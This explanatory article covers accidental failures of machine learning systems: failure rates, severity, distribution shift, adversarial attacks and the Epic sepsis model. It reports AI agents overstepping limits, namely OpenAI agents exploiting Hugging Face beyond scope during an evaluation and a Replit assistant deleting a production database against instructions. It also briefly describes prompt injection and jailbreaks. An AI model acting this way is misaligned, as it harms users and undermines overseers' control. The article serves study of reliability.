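# Rare and anomalous failures of machine learning systems on benign inputs

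## What counts as a failure on a benign input

A benign-input failure is a harmful or plainly wrong output or action by a machine learning system in response to a benign input, meaning an input or request that arises in legitimate use and that nobody designed to cause a failure. "Benign" describes only where the input came from, so the result can still be as serious as a car crash or a deleted database. These failures sometimes occur in systems that steer cars, estimate which hospital patients will get worse, or answer questions. They also occur in agents, which are systems built around a language model that use tools to run commands or edit files on a user's behalf.

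### Fitting a model to examples

A programmer writes the rules for ordinary software, but nobody writes them for a machine learning system. Engineers start with a mathematical function, the model, that contains many adjustable numbers, and they collect examples of inputs paired with the right answers. (For a language model, the input is a stretch of existing text and the right answer is whatever came next.) A training program runs an example through the model, scores how far off the output was, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a set of numbers that gives good answers on average over the examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is not a list of instructions, so an engineer cannot read through it to find the missing case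 or repair it with a short patch.

Engineers also use examples to test the finished model, holding some back from training for this purpose. If the model gets 9,500 out of 10,000 right, its accuracy on future inputs should be within half a point of 95 per cent. This inference holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test examples, in the same proportions. The probabilities with which different inputs occur are called the input distribution. Opinion polls work under the same condition, so even a well-drawn sample of a thousand Danes is hardly any evidence about Peruvians.

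Even when the distribution of inputs doesn't change, high average accuracy can hide failures on rare inputs. Most stop signs that a driverless car passes are upright, on a pole, at a junction. But Hendrycks and colleagues list others that a car should disregard, such as a sign on a shirt or on the side of a bus, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Such inputs are part of normal use but very rare, and together they make up the tail of the distribution. Suppose one kind turns up once in 100,000 inputs. A test of 1,000 examples has about a one in a hundred chance of including it. If the model got every instance wrong, its overall accuracy would drop by a thousandth of a percentage point, too little to notice. But many rare kinds can add up to a substantial share of inputs. Ten thousand kinds, each with a probability of one in a million, would together make up one input in every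 hundred.

### Rate and severity

The failure rate is the share of inputs, runs or hours of use in which a system fails. People often report the number of failures without the denominator needed to calculate this rate. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an example from driverless cars tested on public roads in California. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times. But Waymo had 0.083 of these incidents per thousand miles and Zoox had 0.593, so Zoox's rate was about seven times as high.

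Severity is how much harm a failure does once it happens. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm:

expected harm per use = failure rate × average severity of a failure

Suppose a hypothetical agent spoils the formatting of a file in one task out of 100, and each repair costs $10. Its failures cost an average of 10 cents a task. A second agent does flawless work except that it wipes a database once in 100,000 tasks, at a cost of $1 million. That averages $10 a task, a hundred times as much, yet the second agent would rank higher by tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product of probability and severity, which it takes from risk analysis of the early 1980s. The paper leaves this measure out of its overall reliability score, on the grounds that averaging it with other qualities would hide the danger of an agent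 that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agent failures tends to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are disastrous. Average severity therefore depends largely on events that may not have happened yet. An estimate based on last month's minor incidents will usually be too low, which also lowers the product of rate and severity. It seems wiser to report rate and severity separately as well as their product.

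At one failure per million requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day fails 1,000 times a day. A developer who tried 1,000 requests before release would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this mismatch between evaluation sets, which hold hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed language models, which process billions daily. The difference in scale can hide failures even if the test queries come from exactly the same distribution as real use, and in practice they often don't. Sheahan (2026) of OpenAI writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some problems appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Whether 1,000 failures a day are tolerable depends on their severity, since wrong drug doses do far more harm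 than misspelt names.

### Four sources

Some failures occur because the world has changed since training. The inputs themselves may change. For example, a mail-sorting machine trained on ten years of envelopes may start sending letters to the wrong depot when the post office introduces a new postcode format. In other cases the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed, as when a familiar set of symptoms starts to indicate a new disease.

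Sometimes the world has not changed and the situation is just rare. For example, a delivery robot that has driven on pavements for two years reaches a street that a fire crew has covered in foam. It classifies the foam as fresh snow and drives into the hoses.

A request can also be legitimate but unusual. An archivist asks an agent to merge two folders and keep the older copy of any duplicate. Nearly everyone who merges folders wants the newer copy, and the agent deletes the older ones. Strictly speaking, this is also a rare input, but the files are ordinary and only what the archivist wants is unusual. The agent fails by carrying out the common request instead of the one it received.

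Sometimes a system fails on an input with nothing odd about it. A language model typically produces text by drawing each next piece at random, weighted by probabilities it has just computed, so the same request can lead to different answers. For example, an assistant might correctly convert the same twelve-line invoice from euros to dollars every morning for weeks, then swap two of the lines the next time.

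Running the same input repeatedly helps to tell these apart. If it fails in all of a hundred runs, the input is the cause, whereas a single failure comes from something in that run. Real cases are often a mixture, because a slightly odd request may raise the chance of a bad run from one in a million to one in fifty. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, since new training data may fix the sorting machine but would do little for the invoice.

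### From accidents and misuse to reliability

Researchers used to sort the harms of AI mainly by human intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition of an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer might have specified the wrong objective, had the right objective but no practical way to check it often, or had a good objective but trained the system on poor or narrow data. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. Given the wrong objective, it might knock over a vase to clean faster. If it had the right objective but had trained only in offices, it might use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor.

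In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Arnold and Toner (2021) distinguished unintended disasters from deliberate misuse, such as an attack with a swarm of drones. Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar distinction within robustness research, between unpredictable accidents and carefully crafted threats.

The scheme was never tidy, partly because misuse and attack are different things. A person who gets a chatbot to write a fraudulent letter is misusing a system that works, whereas an attacker makes a system fail. Arnold and Toner also classify it as an accident when stickers keep a car's vision system from recognizing a stop sign, although somebody has to put the stickers there on purpose. They were grouping by weakness, and a vision system that unusual inputs can throw off is weak whether those inputs come from a prankster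 or from the weather.

By 2026 much of the discussion had adopted the vocabulary of reliability engineering, which is used in aircraft and reactor safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes these failures as "malfunctions", lists failure on unfamiliar or unusual inputs as one type, and treats deliberate attacks separately. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and evidence. The envelope covers the intended users and the input distribution, among other things, and the evidence no longer holds once those conditions change materially. With this approach, engineers can measure when, how often and how badly a system fails instead of asking about motive. Researchers still differ on whether to include attacks. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in the envelope,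 while Rabanser and colleagues consider only natural variation and incidental faults, which is close to the idea of a benign input.

### Cases near the border

If a user tells an agent to "clean up this server" without mentioning that one folder holds the only copy of the payroll, and the agent deletes that folder, this counts as a failure on a benign input. The user was careless but was doing legitimate work and intended no harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind define misuse as requiring a user who intentionally instructs the system to cause harm. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also count incomplete instructions as benign. They argue that no instruction can be complete, since it would have to state every relevant constraint.

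Without a limit, every instruction a user regrets would count as a system failure. A related argument in Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) provides a usable one. Almost any bad outcome can look "unintended" afterwards, so the standard should be fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time. If a user names the payroll folder, confirms the deletion and regrets it the next day, the system has not failed. Nor has an agent failed if it stops to ask which folders matter. Pan and colleagues count stepping back or calling in a person as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion.

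**A document that misleads by accident.** Many language-model systems retrieve passages from a collection of documents and add them to the model's input alongside the user's question. In *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, Willison (2024) describes a system of this kind that a developer built on the documentation for Willison's own software. When asked about the meaning of life, the system replied in the character of a witty gerbil, because harmless text in the documentation had steered the model. The same text would have been an attack if someone had planted it to hijack the answers. Only the document's history distinguishes the two cases, and this input was benign because no attacker was involved.

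The gerbil case caused no damage. Arnold and Toner imagine a more serious case, in which an engineer debugging a power grid's public data feed accidentally lets simulated figures into it. The figures show a huge surplus of electricity, and a utility's software shuts down several large plants within seconds.

**A fault in the serving software** can cause a benign-input failure even when the model does nothing wrong. This software is the conventional code between the user and the model, which passes requests along, fetches documents and calls other programs. Suppose it cuts off the last paragraph of a patient's notes, and the model gives advice that is sound for the remaining text but dangerous for the patient. The doctor sent a normal request, so the system has failed on a benign input. Someone interested only in models could reasonably leave such cases out, but Pan and colleagues include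 them, and one of their examples suggests why. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it, although each component appears to have worked when looked at alone.

Authors disagree most about whether to count **an agent that breaks rules to reach a goal it was legitimately given**. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Großmann recounts that METR, an independent evaluator, called this a "misalignment incident". One agent had written that the task was impossible, that the exploit was outside the intended scope and that its peers were using it, but it carried on.

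Shah and colleagues would put such a case under misalignment, their term for a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "mistakes" for harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise lists breaking one instruction to satisfy another under "strategic or agentic misalignment". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "misalignment" more broadly still, to include AI systems that behave unexpectedly in general. Amodei and colleagues, however, counted a robot that games its objective as an accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps that older usage, calling harm "accidental" if nobody intended it, even if the system causes it while carrying out its task very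 effectively. For agents that operate a computer, Jones, Zhang and colleagues study only harm that the agent works towards, nearly the opposite of Shah and colleagues' "mistakes", and leave out plain slips.

If failures are defined by input and outcome, they include cases where an agent given a legitimate task breaks a rule and does harm. The alternative is to classify cases by what the system knew, which is hard to establish from outside. For example, Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The deletion alone does not show whether the assistant lost track of the instruction or overrode it. Großmann makes the general point that a harmful outcome cannot by itself show misalignment.

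Including these cases does make the arithmetic harder to interpret. Multiplying a failure rate by a billion requests gives the right average whatever the cause, but the failures may not be spread evenly. Agents that meet the same obstacle and copy one another's workaround can fail on the same day and against the same target.

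## How these failures differ from attacks

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests gives a sound forecast of failures only if nobody picks the requests to make the system fail. When an attacker picks them, the failure rate is of little use, because it averages over inputs that the attacker has no reason to send.

### Average loss and maximum loss

Both situations can be described with a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but it could also be the cost of the harm in dollars. Ordinary use draws inputs from a distribution, so the quantity of interest is the average:

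expected loss = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is an input, y is its right answer, and h is the model, so h(x) is the model's output. The loss is ℓ, and D is the distribution of inputs with their right answers. E is the average over D, in which common inputs weigh more than rare ones. The expected loss is the failure rate if ℓ is the 0-or-1 loss, or the expected harm per use if ℓ is in dollars.

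An attacker chooses the input, so the average gives way to a maximum:

maximum loss = max ℓ(h(x), y) over all x in A

A is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, and y is again the right answer to x. The formula contains no probabilities, so an input that ordinary users would send once in a century counts as much as one they send every minute.

An average can't exceed the maximum over the same inputs. If A contained everything that ordinary users send, a system with a maximum loss of zero would have no benign-input failures either. Nobody can guarantee that for a large model, so researchers usually work with a much smaller A. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the standard version, in which the attacker receives an ordinary input and may add a small change δ from a permitted set Δ:

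adversarial risk = E[max ℓ(h(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ]

This measure takes the maximum over changes to each starting point, then averages over starting points. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a good score is therefore not a worst-case guarantee. They also looked for a real system that someone would have to attack with changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can visibly crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers don't mind. Δ therefore tends to leave out many of the changes that real attackers make, and many of those caused by weather and careless users.

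### Searching for a one-in-ten-million input

If the inputs that make a system fail have a combined probability of 1 in 10 million in ordinary use, then at a billion requests a day it would fail about 100 times a day with no attacker involved.

If one ordinary input in 10 million causes a failure, an attacker who tries such inputs at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure after 10 million tries and a better than 99 per cent chance after 50 million. Attackers can usually do better than guess. With a copy of the model, they can calculate which small changes to an input increase the loss, which is roughly training in reverse. If they can only send requests, they can keep varying whichever input came closest to causing a failure. Attackers who can search in these ways will almost surely find a failing input, and can then send it as often as they like. *AI Risk Management Should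 Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that an attacker who controls a route to failure might trigger it every time, even if accidents trigger it only one time in a million.

The argument depends on the attacker being able to search. Someone limited to 1,000 blind guesses would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a failing input, which is why limits on accounts and queries can be worth having. But blocking the attacker does not reduce the 100 ordinary failures a day. If new training data removed 99 per cent of the failing inputs, measured by probability, ordinary failures would fall from 100 a day to one, but the maximum loss would not change and the attacker would only have to search for longer.

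Communications engineers have long dealt with a similar asymmetry. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe a sender who attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver can detect accidental damage. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion times, but someone who alters the message on purpose can recompute the checksum and avoid detection every time. A code that depends on a secret key detects both accidental and deliberate changes, but machine learning defences against attacks may not also protect against accidental failures.

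### Practical differences

Intent defines an attack but, as the gerbil case showed, it can't be seen in the input. Gilmer and colleagues likewise define an adversarial example by who supplied it and why. Some cases are unclear. Qi and colleagues give the example of people who send a chatbot provocative messages out of curiosity or for fun, as people did with Microsoft's Tay. If they choose the messages because these make the system fail, they are attackers, though rather harmless ones.

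Attacks can do more damage than accidents because an attacker can deliberately repeat a failure. One of Britain's largest banks used to store each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number. Anderson and Needham recount in *Programming Satan's Computer* that a thief with a card-encoding machine put someone else's account number on his own card, withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN and taught the trick to others. A scratched card would almost never have turned one valid account number into another, so as an accident this fault would have cost the bank very little. Anderson and Needham compare designing against such an opponent to programming a computer that gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call this Satan's computer, as opposed to Murphy's, which has only ordinary faults.

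After a repair, ordinary users keep sending the same kinds of input, so the repair stays useful until conditions change, whereas attackers look for a way around it. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. If the defender moves first, the defence has to withstand every attack that anyone might design with knowledge of it. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

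Attackers also choose their victims and often profit, as the card thief did, whereas a benign-input failure harms whoever happens to be using the system or standing nearby, and usually nobody gains from it. This difference may affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues call the whole area murky, but suggest that under United States law a company with no safeguards could be liable for a harmful failure, while one with good safeguards might escape liability if users deliberately got round them.

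An ordinary failure may leave only a single unremarkable request in the log, with an answer that looks fine and no complaint, whereas an attack by trial and error often leaves many near-identical requests from a few accounts, most of them unsuccessful. In the example above, if the failures were independent, the daily count would mostly stay between 80 and 120, spread over many users. A day with 400 would mean that something had changed, but the cause could be a faulty software update as easily as an attacker. Past counts are also a much better guide to accidents than to attacks, because a year without a successful attack may mean only that nobody had tried hard yet.

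### From errors in noise to errors nearby

A single defect in a model could produce both kinds of failure, although these differences suggest two separate problems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that this happens in image classifiers.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Ford and colleagues took an image that a model classified correctly and made noisy copies of it by adding independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each number. The model misclassified a share μ of the copies. They asked how far the original was from the nearest image that the model misclassifies.

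The answer is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, like a wall at distance d from the original image. Noise can push the image in thousands of directions, but only movement straight towards the wall brings it any closer. That one component of the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, whatever the size of the image. The model fails when the component exceeds d. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t, then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so

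d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is Φ run backwards, from a probability to a value of t. Take noise of size σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 0.01. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the distance d is about 0.23.

Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consist of 3,072 numbers each. With σ = 0.1, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of σ√3072, or about 5.54, from the original. This is more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error, yet the model misclassifies only one noisy copy in a hundred, because nearly all of the movement runs parallel to the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications. An attacker who knows where the boundary is can move the image straight toward it and cause an error with a much smaller change.

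Lowering the error rate helps little against attacks. If μ fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, a 100,000-fold improvement, d would rise only from 0.23 to 0.52, so the attacker would have to go a little more than twice as far.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured several. For each test image, they compared the noise level that produced 1 per cent errors with the distance to the nearest error a search program could find. Most results were close to the formula. In one case, a model classified 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found an error at 0.024, so the flat boundary is only a rough guide.

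The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality bounds the distance to an error without assuming anything about the boundary's shape. If a model misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a given μ, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error is greatest when the boundary is flat. The theorem does not prove that the original, clean image has an error nearby.

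Given this result, a model that still makes mistakes in noise should be expected to have errors close to the original inputs, so it is hard to treat small adversarial changes as a separate, unexplained defect. The result also offers an easy check on proposed defences, which is whether they improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had improved the models' accuracy in noise.

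A defence against attacks does not necessarily prevent accidental failures. The main defence, adversarial training, trains the model on inputs altered to raise the loss as much as possible. In the same experiments, it improved accuracy on noisy and blurred images but reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, accuracy fell from about 86 per cent to 55 per cent. Fog changes an image far more than the small set Δ allows, so a low maximum loss over Δ does not guarantee accuracy in fog. Training on noise also gave only narrow protection. One model trained that way classified 57 per cent of very noisy images correctly, but only 10 per cent after JPEG compression had altered the files in ways that people can hardly see.

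A model that gets an input wrong close to a benign one may still rarely err under random noise, because the region of wrong answers may be so thin that random changes almost never hit it. One model for handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks without improving on noisy inputs. Random noise is also a laboratory substitute for the variation in ordinary use, and robustness to artificial changes often doesn't carry over to natural ones.

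### Rewording a request

Users word the same request in different ways, although text has no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to every pixel. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective, and then estimated how likely other models were to comply. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The chance was 19 per cent for the worst of the 25 paraphrases, which asked how to spread xenophobic beliefs most "potently".

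Even this small set shows the difference between average and maximum. If users chose among the 25 paraphrases equally often, the worst one alone would bring the average to at least 0.8 per cent, thousands of times the figure for the original wording. Someone with no special skill could get 19 per cent by trying all 25 and keeping the worst.

These were harmful requests, so the experiment is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of failures on benign inputs. Angell and colleagues also measured flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions. But they used leading questions, because a typical harmless question produces such faults too rarely to measure easily, and they did not repeat the paraphrasing test on these questions. Jones, Zhang and colleagues come closer to the benign case with an automated search for ordinary instructions that lead agents to do harm. Such a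 search finds the worst case among benign inputs, so it shows that such an instruction exists but not how often anyone would send it.

The contrast with attacks is also less clear at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues define two measures for a batch of queries drawn from real use. Worst-query risk is the highest failure probability of any query in the batch, while aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure if the model answers each query once. With 1,000 queries that each fail one time in 1,000, the worst-query risk is 0.1 per cent but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent. A batch in which one query fails 63 per cent of the time and the rest never fail has the same aggregate risk. An attacker would much prefer the second batch, although the first is just as likely to produce a failure in ordinary use.

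The worst query a service receives gets worse as the number of queries grows, so a service with a billion requests a day will receive some very bad ones by chance. But it receives only what users actually send, while an attacker can also try strings of characters that no user would ever type. Perhaps for this reason, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines resistance to the worst attack separately from stability under small changes of input before relating the two.

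### One problem or two

Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers who study attacks and those who study corrupted images are working on "essentially the same problem". Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be possible to unify the two areas, since a system built for the worst conditions may also cope better with randomly bad ones. The main argument for this view is that accidents can trigger the same weaknesses that attacks exploit. Lin and colleagues note that a system that accepts its inputs too readily is easier to hijack with planted text. The gerbil case exposed the same weakness by accident.

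Sometimes one remedy covers both attacks and failures on benign inputs. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a driverless car has to cope with stop signs blown over by the wind and with junctions where a needed sign was never installed. A vandal who knocks a sign down creates much the same scene, so a car that handles a missing sign safely is protected in all three cases.

The case for treating accidental failures and attacks separately is strongest when a defence against attacks makes ordinary failures more common. Robey and colleagues report that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence stopped every attack on the service with a billion daily requests but raised its ordinary failure probability from 1 to 3 in 10 million. It would add 200 failures a day, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on how many attacks it stopped and how much harm they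 would have done. Robey and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model is trained to withstand most small changes and ignore a chosen share of them. When they required resistance to 99 per cent of changes on CIFAR-10, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points. This target seems sensible for accidents but is weaker against attackers, because they will search for the remaining 1 per cent.

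Qi and colleagues worry that treating accidental failures and attacks as one problem leads people to neglect one of them. Safety training and filters reduce accidental harm from language models, but jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, easily defeat them. Someone who judged these measures only by their record against attackers might discard them. Security can also be neglected. In one of Meta's reports on its Llama models, Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", and none of those five referred to attacks on the model. American regulators had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance for medical devices in 2014, even though makers already had to manage safety risks.

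On balance, it makes sense to search for attacks and benign failures together but to score them and choose remedies for them separately. Suppose a team of testers hired to attack a system finds 20 weaknesses in a week, and ordinary users run into only two of them. The developer can't tell which two from the testers' list alone and needs to know what users actually send.

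## When the world differs from the training data

The change to a new postcode format exposed the mail-sorting machine to distribution shift, a difference between training and use in either the distribution of inputs or the relation between inputs and answers. Distribution shift can make a system fail more often even if nobody has changed the system, and on inputs that look ordinary to the people who send them.

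### Three kinds of shift

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x, p(y) the frequency of an answer y, and p(y|x) the probability that y is the right answer to x. The reverse, p(x|y), is the probability of x among cases whose right answer is y. The probability of meeting a given input together with a given answer splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), does not. Entrants in an early handwriting competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, trained their systems on samples from Census workers, but the official test used samples from high-school students. The same written shape stood for the same digit in both groups, so only the inputs had changed. Systems with less than 1 per cent error on held-back Census samples did much worse on the students'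 writing, as Thomas, Block and Goldblum recount in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026). The computer scientist Yann LeCun later mixed both groups into the training and test halves of a new collection, MNIST. That made the test fair, but a good score on it is still weak evidence of how a system will perform on a third group of writers.

In *label shift*, the frequency of each label, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs for each label, p(x|y), stays the same. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that the rate of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, ranged from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent of patient encounters across four American health systems. Suppose a warning system catches 60 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients, wherever it is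 used. At the highest of these rates, 31 per cent of its alerts would be right, and at the lowest only 12 per cent. Anyone who knows the new rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule. A patient with an estimated risk of 50 per cent at the health system with the highest rate should get an estimate of 23 per cent at the one with the lowest, for identical symptoms.

In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives the example of a search model that learned from 2018 data to match the query "current US president" with documents about Donald Trump. The right answer became Joe Biden in January 2021 and Trump again in January 2025, so an unchanged model would have become wrong and then right again.

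### An unchanged model with falling accuracy

Average accuracy can drop even when a model handles every kind of input exactly as well as before. Suppose a model reads medical scans and is right on 99 per cent of common cases but only 60 per cent of scans from an older machine. If w is the older machine's share of all scans, then

accuracy = (1 − w) × 99% + w × 60%

When w is 1 per cent, accuracy is 98.6 per cent. If the hospital network takes over some rural clinics and w grows to 20 per cent, accuracy falls to 91.2 per cent. Even though the model has not changed, its failure rate rises more than sixfold, from 1.4 to 8.8 per cent.

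A developer who knew both accuracies could have forecast this, but the original test probably would not have provided them. A test of 1,000 scans would include about ten from the older machine. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 80 per cent of the time each have about a one in five chance of getting exactly seven of those ten right.

Accuracy could fall below 91.2 per cent, and would be 60 per cent if every scan came from the older machine. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, warns that the error can be arbitrarily large when a system is used mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly.

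### A cue that stops working

The calculation takes the 60 per cent as given. A model can do badly on some inputs because it relies on a cue that held in the training data but doesn't hold for those inputs.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous, and the model relied strongly on the ink. Suppose the training set has 500 cancers and 500 harmless lesions, with ink around 400 of the cancers and 25 of the harmless ones. A rule that looks only for ink is right on 875 of the 1,000 photographs, so training pushes the model towards using the ink because doing so greatly lowers the loss. The held-back test photographs come from the same clinics and carry the same marks, so the model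 scores well on them too. If a clinic then uses the model before any doctor has examined the patients, the photographs have no ink, and a model that had learned only this rule would call every lesion harmless.

This changes both the inputs and how likely an unmarked photograph is to show cancer. In the invented training set, 17 per cent of the unmarked photographs showed cancer. In the clinic, if cancer is as common as before, half of the unmarked photographs do.

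More photographs from the same clinics would not help. As D'Amour and colleagues note, a doctor's judgement may draw on information that the image lacks, so the most accurate possible model for the training distribution has to use the doctor's ink marks. The developer could crop the marks out, or collect photographs from clinics where doctors mark lesions differently or not at all. A detector for unfamiliar inputs might not flag a photograph without ink, since there is nothing unusual about it.

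### Equal test scores, different models

Ink would mislead almost any model trained on those photographs. But D'Amour and colleagues focused mainly on another mechanism, underspecification, in which many models perform equally well on the data and chance during training determines which one the developer gets.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 fits both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, and no amount of early case data can distinguish the two pairs. Under the standard equations for an epidemic, 30 per cent of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5 per cent with the second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on its starting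 guess.

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so many more such ties are possible. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

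They also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting values. The training data covered four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies differed from one another more than they did on the standard test, and the smaller sample did not easily explain this. How well the model worked for a hospital using the fifth camera would therefore depend partly on those random starting values.

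The two mechanisms can also combine. Copies of the language model BERT trained from different seeds scored about equally well at judging how similar two sentences are, but some tied professions to men or women much more strongly than others. The correlation between these associations and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So the seed can influence how much a model relies on a given cue.

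A developer can retrain a model several times and compare the copies on shifted data. If they all fail alike, the training data probably contain a misleading cue. If their results vary, the developer can keep the one that performs best, perhaps without losing ordinary accuracy. But this requires test data that resemble the shift the model will face, and a developer without photographs from the fifth camera would have had no reason to prefer one copy over another.

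### The Epic sepsis model

Outside the laboratory, distribution shift is hard to separate from other causes of poor performance. In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical-records software company, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's past scores at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Their sample covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations.

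The model's area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalizations but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7 per cent of all sepsis cases.

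Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to how the model was evaluated. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use, and removed scores from patients whose clinicians had already acted. The team had therefore changed the label y as well as the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues add that the original model used antibiotics as a predictor. Like ink around a lesion, an order for antibiotics shows that a doctor already suspects something.

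Running one model in several places, with one definition of sepsis, gives better evidence of shift. When Wong, Currey and colleagues did this with the original model, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems. An earlier study covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters. It found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from a patient's other problems at those hospitals.

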